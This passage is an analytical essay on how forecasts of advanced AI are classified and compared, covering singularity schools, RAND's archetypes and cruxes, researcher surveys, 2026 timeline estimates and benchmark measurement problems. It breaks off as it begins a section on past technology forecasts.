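It helps an evaluator to know what a forecast assumes, because someone who assumes steady growth should watch for different evidence from someone who assumes self-reinforcing growth. A typology sorts forecasts or scenarios into named types. The main typologies for AI and the long-term future sort by the mechanism of change, the kind of society that results, the method behind the prediction, or the questions that divide forecasters.

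### Sorting by mechanism and by outcome

In a 2007 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, complained that people were mixing up several ideas under the word "singularity". He described three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
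| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | The process runs away and quickly produces minds far beyond human ones |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict, and an evaluator can spot such conflicts without waiting for the forecast date. For example, someone might expect smarter-than-human AI this century and also extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that nobody can know this, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that progress will have departed from that trend long before then.

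The scheme helps less in deciding which school is right. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong Event Horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could predict. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so the claim looks too strong even for chess.

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, sorted images of the future by outcome instead. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) describes how he collected them from company plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and students, and found that nearly all fitted into four groups. In "continued growth", the official view of modern governments, the economy keeps expanding. In "collapse", society falls to a lower level of development or dies out. In "discipline", people give up endless growth and organize life around some set of values. In "transformation",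 technology turns humanity into something posthuman.

Dator uses the four images in workshops, where people imagine living in one of them and discuss how to do well there. Giving the images equal time makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't imply that they are equally likely. Dator also thinks nobody can accurately predict anything except narrow subjects in the near term, yet the essay gives all four images the same probability in the long run, which is itself a forecast. It is an odd forecast because it depends on how the futures are divided. If someone split transformation into one future led by AI and another led by genetic engineering, each of the five futures would get 20%, and the total for transformation would rise from 25% to 40% without any new evidence.

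Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, checked a version of Dator's types against history. They used "baseline" for the continuation of present trends, and replaced discipline with "new equilibrium", in which a challenged system makes compromises to survive. For 78 old sets of scenarios, on subjects from South African politics to the chemical industry, they judged which type each subject had come to resemble. Only 25 sets had reached their target dates. Of these, three subjects were still in the baseline, seven had collapsed, nine had reached a new equilibrium, one was between those two, and five had transformed.

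These results are hard to rely on because the types, like vaguely worded forecasts, lack clear resolution criteria. Hines and colleagues graded the hotel business as having collapsed between 2009 and 2020, but also wrote that the major hotel companies survived the rise of Airbnb and operate much as they did before. They admit that the grading is partly subjective and that they found no clear guidance on when a field has moved from one stage to the next.

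### Choosing a test for each type

A typology is more useful to an evaluator if it helps choose a test. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) presents a typology designed for this purpose. It divides predictions about AI into four types: dated predictions, scenarios ("if these conditions hold, this will follow"), plans ("if someone does this, it will work"), and general claims about the field, such as that AI is impossible. It also lists six ways of arriving at a prediction: a causal model, trend extrapolation without a causal model, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, expert judgment, and non-expert judgment.

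A forecast's method matters more for testing it. An evaluator can vary the inputs of a causal model and see whether the conclusion still holds. A bare trend has no inputs to vary, so Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores, and asking whether the trend would still have held. They tried this on Robin Hanson's model of successive eras of faster growth. Someone who thinks that the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, and that Protestantism was a fluke, can't also accept a model in which the revolution had to come roughly when it did. Moore's law, by contrast, seemed to need only a market economy and no major catastrophe. The exercise shows what else someone has to believe to accept Hanson's model, though it doesn't refute the model.

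To judge a philosophical argument, an evaluator looks for hidden premises and a testable version of the claim. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines can't match human minds. His reason was that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true statement about itself that it can't prove, whereas people can supposedly see that such statements are true. Armstrong and Sotala point out that his argument depends on the premise that a real computer program is more like a perfect logician than like a person. They replace his conclusion with a weaker one, that self-reference will cause problems that programmers of advanced AI must deal with. People can test this version, but it rules out far fewer futures.

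When a prediction rests on expert judgment, an evaluator should examine the expert's task. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and at problems they can break into parts. People who predict the arrival of human-level AI get almost no feedback. They may also have to predict insight, which is much harder than predicting how long a known job will take. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, and asked how anyone would estimate when mathematicians would prove it. Non-experts face the same difficulties, so an evaluator should ignore who they are and consider only their arguments.

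*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a later paper by the pair and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, applies these tools to five famous predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began. According to the paper, the cases illustrate that experts are generally overconfident and that models are better than expert judgment. Five cases chosen for their fame can't show how often these principles hold.

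### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The 2012 paper applied its typology to dated predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for predictions about AI since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor named one. Armstrong did not adjust the dates of predictions about slightly weaker or much stronger AI.

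The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so many of these dates must be wrong by a wide margin. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that the experts were not predicting well.

The paper then compared 62 predictions labelled "expert" with 33 labelled "non-expert". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions, and the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The paper concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. It also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's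 expected death.

The resemblance to failed predictions is less damaging than it sounds. A 1970 prediction of AI in 1990 and a 2010 prediction of AI in 2030 both have a gap of 20 years, but the second could still be right. Predictions with long gaps have also had less chance to fail. A typical gap that stayed at about 20 years from decade to decade would be a better sign that forecasters were predicting out of habit, but the graphs of gaps can't show this because they pool predictions from all decades.

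Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", and 62 of the 95 had that label. The comparison used this label to identify experts, so it counted AI researchers who used a model or an argument instead of bare opinion as non-experts. It counted the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an expert, and it put five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, which came from treating a typology of methods as a typology of people.

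Armstrong then re-sorted the data by the predictor's field, as Grace reports:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, and their forecasts looked rather like those of futurists. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", but called the data incredibly sparse. That window is wider than the original 16 to 25 years, so the percentages for the two windows aren't comparable.

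None of this shows which group was more accurate. AGI researchers may know more, or people who already thought AGI was close may have been more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists that selection effect among the few plausible large biases, along with people being more likely to publish optimistic predictions. Its overall guess is that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but could still be fairly informative.

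The data have also changed. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version has 65 predictions instead of 95. The average predicted date moved from 2040 to 2046 and the median stayed at 2030, but the group did not check the paper's findings against the new version. Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding in 2026, ten years after Grace's post correcting it, to explain why forecasts of AGI are hard to trust. The scatter of predicted dates, but not the claim about experts, still supports caution.

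### RAND's archetypes and cruxes

Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report, sort forecasters by their beliefs about AI progress. One group, the scaling maximalists, expects AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s through current methods, more computing power and some help from AI with the research. One example is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that AI would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years.

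Paradigm-shift advocates think that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is a sound basis but needs important new ideas. The optimists among them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the pessimists in the 2050s or later. The AI researcher Yann LeCun fits this group, since he has argued that today's language models can't reach human level because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan.

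Economic skeptics may agree with either camp about when AGI will arrive, but they doubt that it would change the economy quickly. They expect that change in the 2040s or later.

Under these archetypes are three cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's view substantially.

The capability crux is whether scaling up current methods is enough for AGI. Both sides expect scores on existing tests to keep rising, so those scores can't settle it. Sarma and colleagues would check whether systems that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar problems.

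The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after matching people at key mental tasks. Some expect continuous progress over years, some expect years of progress within months, and some think shortages of hardware, data or ideas would hold progress back for a decade or more. Forecasters also define "slow takeoff" differently. Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, so "slow" means decades or centuries. For Paul Christiano, a slow takeoff means that the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, so two people who both predict a slow takeoff may be predicting very different things. The leading indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is hard for outsiders to check because AI companies hold most of the data.

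The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, yet a study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024. Neither fact settles much, because each side can explain the evidence against it. People who expect slow change can reply that signing up is easier than reorganizing a business, and people who expect fast change can reply that AGI would help people overcome the obstacles to adopting it.

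### Locating a disagreement

Two works from 2025 show how the cruxes are useful. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Sarma and colleagues use *AI 2027* as their most detailed example of scaling maximalism and cite Narayanan and Kapoor for economic skepticism.

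Separating takeoff from diffusion helps an evaluator avoid treating *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* as a simple disagreement about speed and counting evidence against the wrong one. The acceleration in *AI 2027* happens largely inside AI companies and could begin before most businesses had changed how they work, so slow adoption by hospitals or law firms is weak evidence against it. A new record on a programming test is also weak evidence against *AI as Normal Technology*, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long gap between what AI can do and what organizations do with it.

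In late 2025, members of the two groups published a joint essay on their common ground. They agreed that governments need more capacity to follow the AI industry. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. This suggests that much of their disagreement is about whether strong AGI is near. If so, the disagreement is closer to the capability crux than to the diffusion crux, where it is classified in the archetypes.

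### Testing the RAND scheme

A good typology should assign every serious view to exactly one type. Views of different types should predict different observations, and the types should still make sense after new evidence comes in.

Many views don't fit any of the RAND archetypes. Sarma and colleagues describe two main positions on capability, three on takeoff and two on diffusion, which makes twelve combinations, but their summary table has only four rows, even with the paradigm-shift camp split in two. Someone could coherently think that scaling will produce AGI, that progress will then run into bottlenecks, and that businesses will adopt AGI quickly, but no archetype covers that view. None covers people who expect AI progress to stall for a long time either, although the report calls such a stall plausible. Dator's scheme similarly leaves out futures in which little changes.

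The archetypes also overlap. A person who expects scaling to produce AGI by 2030, and the economy to need another twenty years to absorb it, is both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that individuals often hold hybrid views, and they treat diffusion as a separate dimension. But if diffusion is separate, it shouldn't define one of the three archetypes. It would be better to drop the labels and ask each forecaster for a probability on each crux. Those probabilities could also be scored later.

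The arrival date of AGI would do little to show which camp was right. LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. A decade from then is 2034, close to the early 2030s that scaling maximalists expect. If AGI arrived in 2033, the date would fit both views, and people would have to look at how developers had built it to judge between them.

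Scaling maximalists and paradigm-shift advocates might still disagree about which view an advance supports. Scaling maximalists allow for small improvements in method, while some paradigm-shift advocates ask only for targeted innovations, and the typology has no rule for telling the two apart. If a company adds a new training method to a large neural network and its abilities jump, a maximalist can call the method a refinement while a paradigm-shift advocate calls it the missing idea. To prevent this, forecasters would have to say beforehand which changes they would count as a new paradigm.

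Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* has clearer boundaries, because it sorts explosions by which feedback loops are needed for AI to speed up its own progress. In a software explosion, better software is enough. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs. A full-stack explosion needs both, and also needs AI to improve chip production, which has the longest delays because it requires building factories. These types lead to different expectations. If progress accelerated for years on the same stock of chips, that would point to the software type. If it accelerated only after new factories opened, the full-stack type would be more likely.

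RAND's categories sort forecasts mainly by their reasons and only loosely by their dates, so they still apply when a forecaster changes a date but keeps the reasoning. Kokotajlo did this in late 2025, when he moved a central estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 without giving up the reasoning behind *AI 2027*. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". That description is consistent with both a rapid and a gradual takeoff, because people who expect a gradual takeoff also predict that AI will help a little with AI research before it helps a lot. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing how much faster the research went.

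Another test of the categories is whether AI can solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous and very hard mathematics questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. A solution would seriously weaken the view, held by one strand of the paradigm-shift camp, that current systems can't make creative leaps and that people will therefore have to find the ideas that lead to AGI. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

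Such a proof matters less for the other views. Paradigm-shift advocates who want only targeted innovations can accept it, particularly if the developers have changed their methods. Economic skeptics can accept it too, since a theorem is not evidence of how soon a factory or hospital will reorganize. The archetypes classify people poorly, but the cruxes make it fairly easy to see whose view an event should change.

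### Judging a vision by its premises

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, has proposed judging each vision of technology by its premises rather than its type. Evaluators can't compare a vision with the future when it appears, but they can identify its premises and ask how well supported each one is. Some premises will be established knowledge. Others will be expectations that present knowledge supports, assumptions that other things stay the same, or assumptions made just to get started.

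The forecast that AI will do most AI research by 2030 and that progress will then accelerate depends on several premises. One is that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which Sarma and colleagues report from measurements. Another is that investors will keep paying for this growth, which assumes that present conditions continue. A third is that the length of task AI can complete half the time will keep doubling, as it did about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The last two are that success at long programming tasks carries over to research, and that returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate. These two have much less support than the growth in computing power, so the precise measurements shouldn't make readers much more confident in the conclusion.

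Armstrong and Sotala recommend a similar search for hidden assumptions because it can turn a disagreement between experts into a narrower question that may be answerable. They add that an evaluator can word premises to make one side look good or bad, and can keep adding refinements until the forecast is a hundred pages of special cases. They advise stopping when most parties agree that the listed assumptions are the real sources of disagreement.

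The main objection to judging forecasts by their premises is that a forecast can be wrong even when its premises look sound. If a forecast needs five independent premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. Well-supported premises can also be wrong, as physicists learned when they found superconductors working at three times the temperature they had thought possible. And a list of premises includes only what somebody thought to write down, so a forecast of AI progress might fail because of a war or a new law that isn't on the list.

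Evaluators may also be bad at telling which premises are sound, especially if they belong to the same field as the forecaster and share its blind spots. To test this, someone would have to rate the premises of many forecasts in advance and see whether the highly rated forecasts came true more often. Until then, it is safer to use premises to reject a forecast than to endorse one, because evaluators learn much less from finding nothing wrong than from finding two premises that contradict each other, as in the extension of Moore's law to 2099, which shows that the argument fails.

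## When can two AI forecasts be compared?

Two forecasts with different dates don't necessarily disagree. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because the researcher is predicting AI's capabilities and the economist its effect on the labour market.

A forecast that doesn't define what it predicts can't conflict with any other forecast. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 might define it differently and still agree with Benaich about everything AI will do in 2027.

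### Three possible targets

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists when some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people use that capability in widely available products or workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a large scale.

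AI researchers mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic transformation. One person can also give an early date for capability and a late one for transformation. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). Most of the experts expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term.

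To convert a date for one stage into a date for another, someone has to forecast the gap between them. Metaculus has questions about this gap. In mid-2026, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% for the world's annual economic growth five years after AGI, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 3.4% to 11.6%. The low end is not far above ordinary growth, while the high end would be unprecedented, so people could agree on the date of AGI and still disagree widely about what follows. Past lags, such as the one for electrification, are a weak guide to the gap because software spreads almost instantly over the internet.

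### What AI researchers predicted in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey covered two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

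Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between the two medians is hard to make sense of. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the tasks that make up any job, so the two events should come at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as also requiring adoption, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" for both targets.

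Some respondents may have ignored that instruction. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The earlier questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right, but the gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to that survey put full automation 122 years away and HLMI about 45.

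A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The median for HLMI was around 2040, 17 years away, when respondents named years, and around 2057, 34 years away, when they gave probabilities. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

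This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still seems real, because both surveys used almost identical questions. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 answer. The 2023 survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations changed than of when HLMI will arrive.

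The figures are also three years old. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its results as still to come.

Comparisons with other surveys are harder because researchers have used the name HLMI for different things. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined it as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Both definitions are easier to meet than one that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A chart of HLMI forecasts over time that mixed the three definitions would partly show changes in the definition.

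### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel. Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in November.

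| Forecast | Target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
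| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median of September 2027 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "General" AI | Median of November 2030; middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work, if nobody deliberately slows progress much | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Metaculus targets are lists of tests. According to The Decoder, a single weakly general system must, among other things, solve the mathematics part of a US college admission test from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question, as quoted in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It also includes a robotics test.

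The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, but the targets are very different. The institute's target leaves out physical work and allows the AI to fail a tenth of the tasks and cost more than people. Machines that met the HLMI definition would have nearly all the abilities the institute requires, so the institute's target should be reached first. Yet the institute's experts gave it a median of 2050, three years later than the AI researchers' date for HLMI. Either the two groups disagree about AI, or the wording of the questions affected their answers.

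This test doesn't work for the Metaculus and institute forecasts, because neither target includes the other. An AI could outperform most lawyers and accountants but fail the robotics test, or pass every Metaculus test and still be worse than a good lawyer. Sarma and colleagues think Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which probably makes its dates earlier, but nobody can say how much of the twenty-year gap this explains.

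The institute's question is also unusual in how it resolves, because respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. An earlier question had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the institute had reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The two are different, since someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would give almost no chance to a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its report. Its AGI question does ask for a probability, but of the panel agreeing that AGI exists rather than of AGI existing.

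### Turning a median into a probability

Suppose one forecaster puts the median 24 years away and another gives a 20% chance within 12 years. To see whether they disagree, we need to know how the first forecaster thinks the chance changes from year to year.

There is a 50% chance that the event doesn't happen in 24 years. If the yearly chance is constant, the chance that it doesn't happen in 12 years is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. The chance that it happens within 12 years is therefore about 29%, and the yearly chance is 2.8%.

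Other assumptions give different answers. A convenient formula for the chance that the event happens within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-(t/m)^k}$$

where $m$ is the median and $k$ sets the shape. The yearly chance is constant when $k$ is 1, rises over time when $k$ is higher and falls when it is lower.

| Yearly chance | $k$ | Chance within 12 years | Years until the chance reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
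| Falling | 0.5 | 39% | 265 |
| Constant | 1 | 29% | 80 |
| Rising in proportion to time | 2 | 16% | 44 |
| Rising faster | 3 | 8% | 36 |

All four forecasters in the table would report the same median. The falling chance might suit someone who thinks today's investment will either produce AGI soon or run out. A rising chance makes more sense for someone who thinks several inventions have to come first.

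The median date from the institute's experts happens to be 2050, 24 years after the survey. They also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A $k$ of about 1.4 fits those dates and gives a 23% chance by 2038. But all these figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the probabilities by the 80% chance of that lowers the chance by 2038 to about 18% and moves the median to about 2057. These results are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

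The correction sharpens the contrast with the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues fitted curves that eventually reach 100%, so their median of 2047 already covers the whole distribution. After the correction, the easier target has a median about ten years later than the harder one.

The 2023 answers for HLMI also have a median 24 years away, but they fit a nearly constant yearly chance, with a 10% chance of HLMI in the first four years. The curve fitted to the institute's dates gives about 5% for the same period. Some of that difference may come from how each group combined its answers. When researchers average everyone's curves, a few people who expect HLMI very soon can raise the early probability even if most respondents put it near zero.

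### Do forecasters have a common ruler?

Even forecasters who share a target may measure progress towards it differently. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. The audit covers 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed (their developers keep the model's weights private) and 35 are open-weight.

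Many forecasts assume that more training compute (the computation used to build a model) will produce more capable AI. To estimate that relationship, a forecaster needs measures of both compute and capability for the same systems. Costa looked for estimates of training compute and for time horizons from METR, a research organisation that tests AI. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

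Compute estimates existed for 43 systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate and none had a time horizon. Most closed systems had a time horizon, but 19 of the 27 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. These gaps aren't random, because they depend on what companies choose to disclose. A line fitted to the seven systems with both measures would also mix the effect of compute with the effects of better algorithms, better data and different ways of running the tests.

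Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%) came from one METR programme. If two forecasters rely on that programme, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because any error in METR's tasks would affect both forecasts.

The other problem is that tests change. When most systems score close to 100%, a benchmark is saturated and no longer separates good systems from better ones. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Test questions can also leak into training data. Forecasters therefore have to move to new tests, and a trend across two tests means little unless someone has linked their scales.

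Costa's test for a common scale takes systems with scores on both versions and fits a line:

$$g(\text{new}) = \alpha + \beta \, g(\text{old})$$

Here $g$ is a transformation of the scores, such as the logarithm. If $\beta$ is 1, the new version shifts every transformed score by the same amount and does not change the slope of a trend. Any other value changes the slope.

Across seven systems measured on two versions of METR's time horizon, the slope $\beta$ relating the new version to the old was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling on the old version therefore matched a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double about every 5.8 months on the new version, even though the AI systems were the same. Two forecasters could disagree about the speed of progress only because one had the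 newer data.

The result can also depend on how the scores are expressed. For six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, $\beta$ was 1.31 with raw percentages, 1.98 with logarithms, and 0.98 with log odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%. The log-odds figure is consistent with a shared scale, but its interval, 0.79 to 1.16, also includes departures from 1 of more than 10%. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 systems with scores on both tests.

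The audit's percentages don't describe AI releases in general, because Costa chose the systems partly for having the records needed for the original forecast. The 73% figure also seems to count each of METR's 26 systems twice, once for 50% success and once for 80%. Counting each system once would lower the share to 26 of 45, or 58%. The tests of scale treat the old scores as free of error, and MMLU-Pro tests different skills from MMLU, so there is no reason to expect a perfect match. AI companies may also have much better unpublished data.

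These limits cast more doubt on the specific numbers than on the general criticism. The missing compute estimates are a serious problem for forecasts based on compute, but a much smaller one for forecasts that extend a trend in one test's scores over calendar time. Costa concludes only that a forecast should specify which version of which test it relies on, not that forecasting AI is impossible.

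### Is AGI a single threshold?

A more basic objection is that AGI may not be an event that anyone can date. Sarma and colleagues call AGI a family of related concepts, and AI's abilities are very uneven. They cite a scoring system by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. An average score can rise while one ability stays far below the human level.

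If AI improves unevenly across abilities, people who agree about its progress can still give very different dates for AGI. Suppose everyone expects AI to match people in one more ability each year from 2026 to 2034, and in a tenth and last ability in 2060. Someone who defines AGI as half of the abilities will say 2030, someone who requires 90% will say 2034, and someone who requires all ten will say 2060. This may partly explain the late dates for full automation, since Grace and colleagues had just asked those respondents to think about the last jobs to be automated.

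Forecasts can still be compared if they share a definition that states how much unevenness in AI's abilities to allow. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, requires AI to be able to do 90% of the tasks in each occupation. The cut-off is arbitrary, but two people who use it are predicting the same thing. This doesn't help with forecasts like "AGI 2027", which don't specify a cut-off.

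The reply doesn't show that reaching the AGI threshold will matter much. AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity or biology well before it meets any definition of AGI, which is why several AI companies tie their safety rules to specific abilities. A government worried about cyberattacks would learn more from a forecast of hacking ability than from a forecast of AGI. A shared definition also doesn't end disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

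### Putting two forecasts on a common footing

The forecasts from the institute's experts and from Lifland and colleagues seem to be more than twenty years apart. An evaluator can take the following steps to check how much of that gap is real disagreement.

1. Write out both targets in full and identify their stages. Lifland and colleagues are forecasting a capability that a company might keep to itself. The institute's experts are forecasting a product on sale at a limited price, and a majority of the panel has to accept that it counts.

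2. Check whether one target includes the other. An AI that was better than top experts at virtually everything would have the abilities the institute asks for. Judged by ability alone, the institute's target should come no later, although price, release and the panel's verdict could add a delay.

3. Account for the conditions. The experts' 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they gave a 30% chance to a slowdown that ruled out success before 2028, their 35–65% would become roughly 25–45%.

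4. Convert both forecasts into a probability by the same date, and state the assumed shape. The curve fitted to the experts' dates gives about a 1% chance before 2028. It is a poor guide to a date so close, but even 5% would be far below Lifland and colleagues' range.

5. Compare when the forecasts were made and what the forecasters knew. The experts answered about six months earlier. In between, METR published estimates which, by Lifland and colleagues' calculation, implied that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. They had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November, and it was the biggest single reason for their new dates. The panel might have moved too.

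6. Look for shared evidence and mismatched measurements. Check whether the forecasters used the same version of each test, and count a source they share only once.

7. Look for a crux in whatever gap remains. Here it is probably how much AI will speed up AI research, because a delay in putting a finished system on sale is unlikely to last twenty years.

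## How accurate were past long-range technology forecasts?

Researchers have graded several large sets of long-range forecasts that have come due. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% for one physicist's predictions to 89% for a set about military technology. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the variation arose because the graders chose different kinds of forecasts and used different rules for success.

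### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, a famous work of futurism that listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined how many had happened.

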